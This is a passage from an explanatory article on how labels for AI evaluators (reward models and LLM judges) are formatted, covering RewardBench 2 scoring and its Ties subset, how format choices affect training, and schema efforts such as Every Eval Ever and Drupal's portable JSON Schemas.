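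Ties works differently because its questions have several correct answers. An evaluator has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. For "Name a color of the rainbow", scores of 5.0 for "red", 4.5 for "green" and 3.0 for "brown" meet both conditions. If "red" scored 9.0 instead, the order would still be right, but "red" would score far above "green", which is an equally good answer.

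The Ties test in RewardBench 2 needs a score for each response, but a judge that only picks the best of four doesn't produce scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges of that kind, so it drops Ties, leaving 1,763 prompts. It sets aside another 500 for developing its method, so its "RewardBench 2" results cover 1,263 of the original 1,865 prompts.

The official score is the plain average of the six areas, so dropping one of them, Ties, can change the ranking. In the results that Malik and colleagues published, removing Ties moves the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from sixth place to third. Its average rises from 78.4 to 79.5, while the second-placed judge's average falls from 82.1 to 80.5.

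Malik and colleagues asked each judge to pick the best of four responses and, separately, to rate responses one at a time, then reported the better score. This is fair if the question is how good a judge can be, but it gives judges an advantage over reward models, which have only one way to answer. The leaderboard score also doesn't show which method worked better for each judge.

High accuracy on RewardBench 2 is useful for some jobs and not for others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. They then used 17 reward models to train a chat model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chat models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse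 ones, because they had been built from a different base model than the chat model or trained on different prompts. One benchmark score therefore isn't enough to determine which evaluator is best, even among reward models that all learned from pairs.

### Why the formats haven't converged

The best-supported explanation is that different jobs need different labels. Filters need a pass mark, which comparisons don't provide, and binary verdicts are too coarse for best-of-N sampling. In its advice on graders, OpenAI recommends string checks, which return 0 or 1, for straightforward answers such as the name of a city. For training a model, it recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, because a bare pass or fail doesn't show which changes helped.

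Capable judges also reduce the need to agree on a format. Depending on its prompt, a general-purpose model can compare responses, score them or answer yes or no, so its user can choose a format for each task without collecting new training data. Five of the ten best evaluators on RewardBench 2 at its release were judges. But the fine-tuned judges that Huang and colleagues tested did badly on unfamiliar tasks, so the training format still matters for small specialised judges.

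Existing datasets and training tools also influence the choice of format. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, who created HelpSteer2-Preference, say that Bradley-Terry training and training on scores need data in "different (but incompatible) formats". Before their work, no public dataset had matched labels in both formats. NeMo RL comes ready to load two datasets, both containing preferences, and the TRL guide's first example loads the binarized version of UltraFeedback. A newcomer who follows either guide will therefore train on pairs without choosing to. This inertia better explains why reward models settled on pairs than why judges have no standard format.

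The lack of a standard may also be due to companies keeping their labels private. A company that labels its own data and trains its own evaluator only needs a format that is consistent internally. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, since the evidence would be private too. Secrecy also can't be the main obstacle for everyone, because Atla built Selene Mini from 16 public datasets and still had to convert them all into its own layout.

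Developers may also have little to gain from agreeing on a format. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that scores and comparisons produced almost equally accurate reward models when the loss made full use of the labels. If that holds more widely, no format will become the standard by outperforming the others.

### The case for a standard and the case against

The case for a standard is clearest in benchmark reporting, where researchers have documented problems caused by the lack of one. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores on nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face found conflicting results for one Llama model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and traced them to different testing software. Labels for evaluators can cause similar confusion. If every dataset stated its scale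 and which end is best in the same place, a script could prevent a dataset in which 1 is the best score from being merged with one in which 1 is the worst.

A standard requiring datasets to declare their scoring scale wouldn't have caught UltraFeedback's incorrect scores of 10, because 10 was a valid score. The critiques included next to the scores exposed the error.

The main argument against a standard is that converting every label to one format would lose information, as the conversions described earlier do. A shared layout could also make it easier to merge incompatible datasets by mistake. Two datasets might both contain "score: 4" under different rubrics, and a developer may assume from the matching fields that the scores mean the same thing. The fields "chosen" and "rejected" already cause this kind of confusion between preference data and judgement data.

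These objections apply to a standard label, or to a standard layout that leaves out what the label means. They are much weaker against a standard *description*, which would let annotators record a choice, a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and require them to state which of these it is, what rubric was used and who made the judgment. The remaining drawback is that filling in the fields takes effort, and many developers may not bother if they never expect to share their data.

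### Attempts at a shared schema

Several projects have begun to standardise parts of this record. A *schema* is a formal list of the fields a file may contain and the values each can take.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that researchers should publish models' individual responses to test questions as well as their average scores. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 benchmark items under one schema. An archive like this could supply many responses for judges to evaluate, but a developer would still need labels suited to the judge's task.

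Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, has gone further towards describing the judge. *The portable JSON Schemas* covers separate files for test questions, rubrics and judges. A rubric can combine several checks, for example by requiring all of them to pass or by taking a weighted average. Drupal's May 2026 plan for the judge file includes a prompt template and a choice of three score types: binary, continuous or a set of levels. Rubrics refer to judge prompts by version number, so a later reader can tell which wording produced a verdict. But the template has places for only one output, along with the input, the expected answer and some context, so it suits direct scoring and yes-or-no verdicts, while comparing two outputs would need a workaround.

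The largest attempt at a standard is *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a schema and public database for evaluation results. It grew out of a workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, and its leaders include researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich. According to IBM Research, the database holds about 230,000 results, which the team translated from 31 formats. Each record includes who produced the result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. The schema has fields for the lowest and highest possible scores and for whether lower is better. If a language model did the scoring, the record can include the judge's name and prompt.

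Contributors can leave fields blank, and many have to. IBM Research reports that model providers disclosed important settings, such as temperature (which controls how random outputs are), less than 25% of the time. A stricter schema would have made records more complete but excluded much of the existing data.

*Every Eval Ever* includes a tool for importing RewardBench results, so it can record how accurate an evaluator was, but it wasn't designed to hold the labels that trained the evaluator. It also only partially supports human preferences, such as arena votes between two models. Support for evaluations that involve more than one model is planned for a later, more modular version, according to EvalEval's *Review summary*, a collection of comments on version 0.2.2 of the schema. Pairwise comparisons need that support because even one arena vote involves two models, and a judge's verdict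 on the same pair adds a third.
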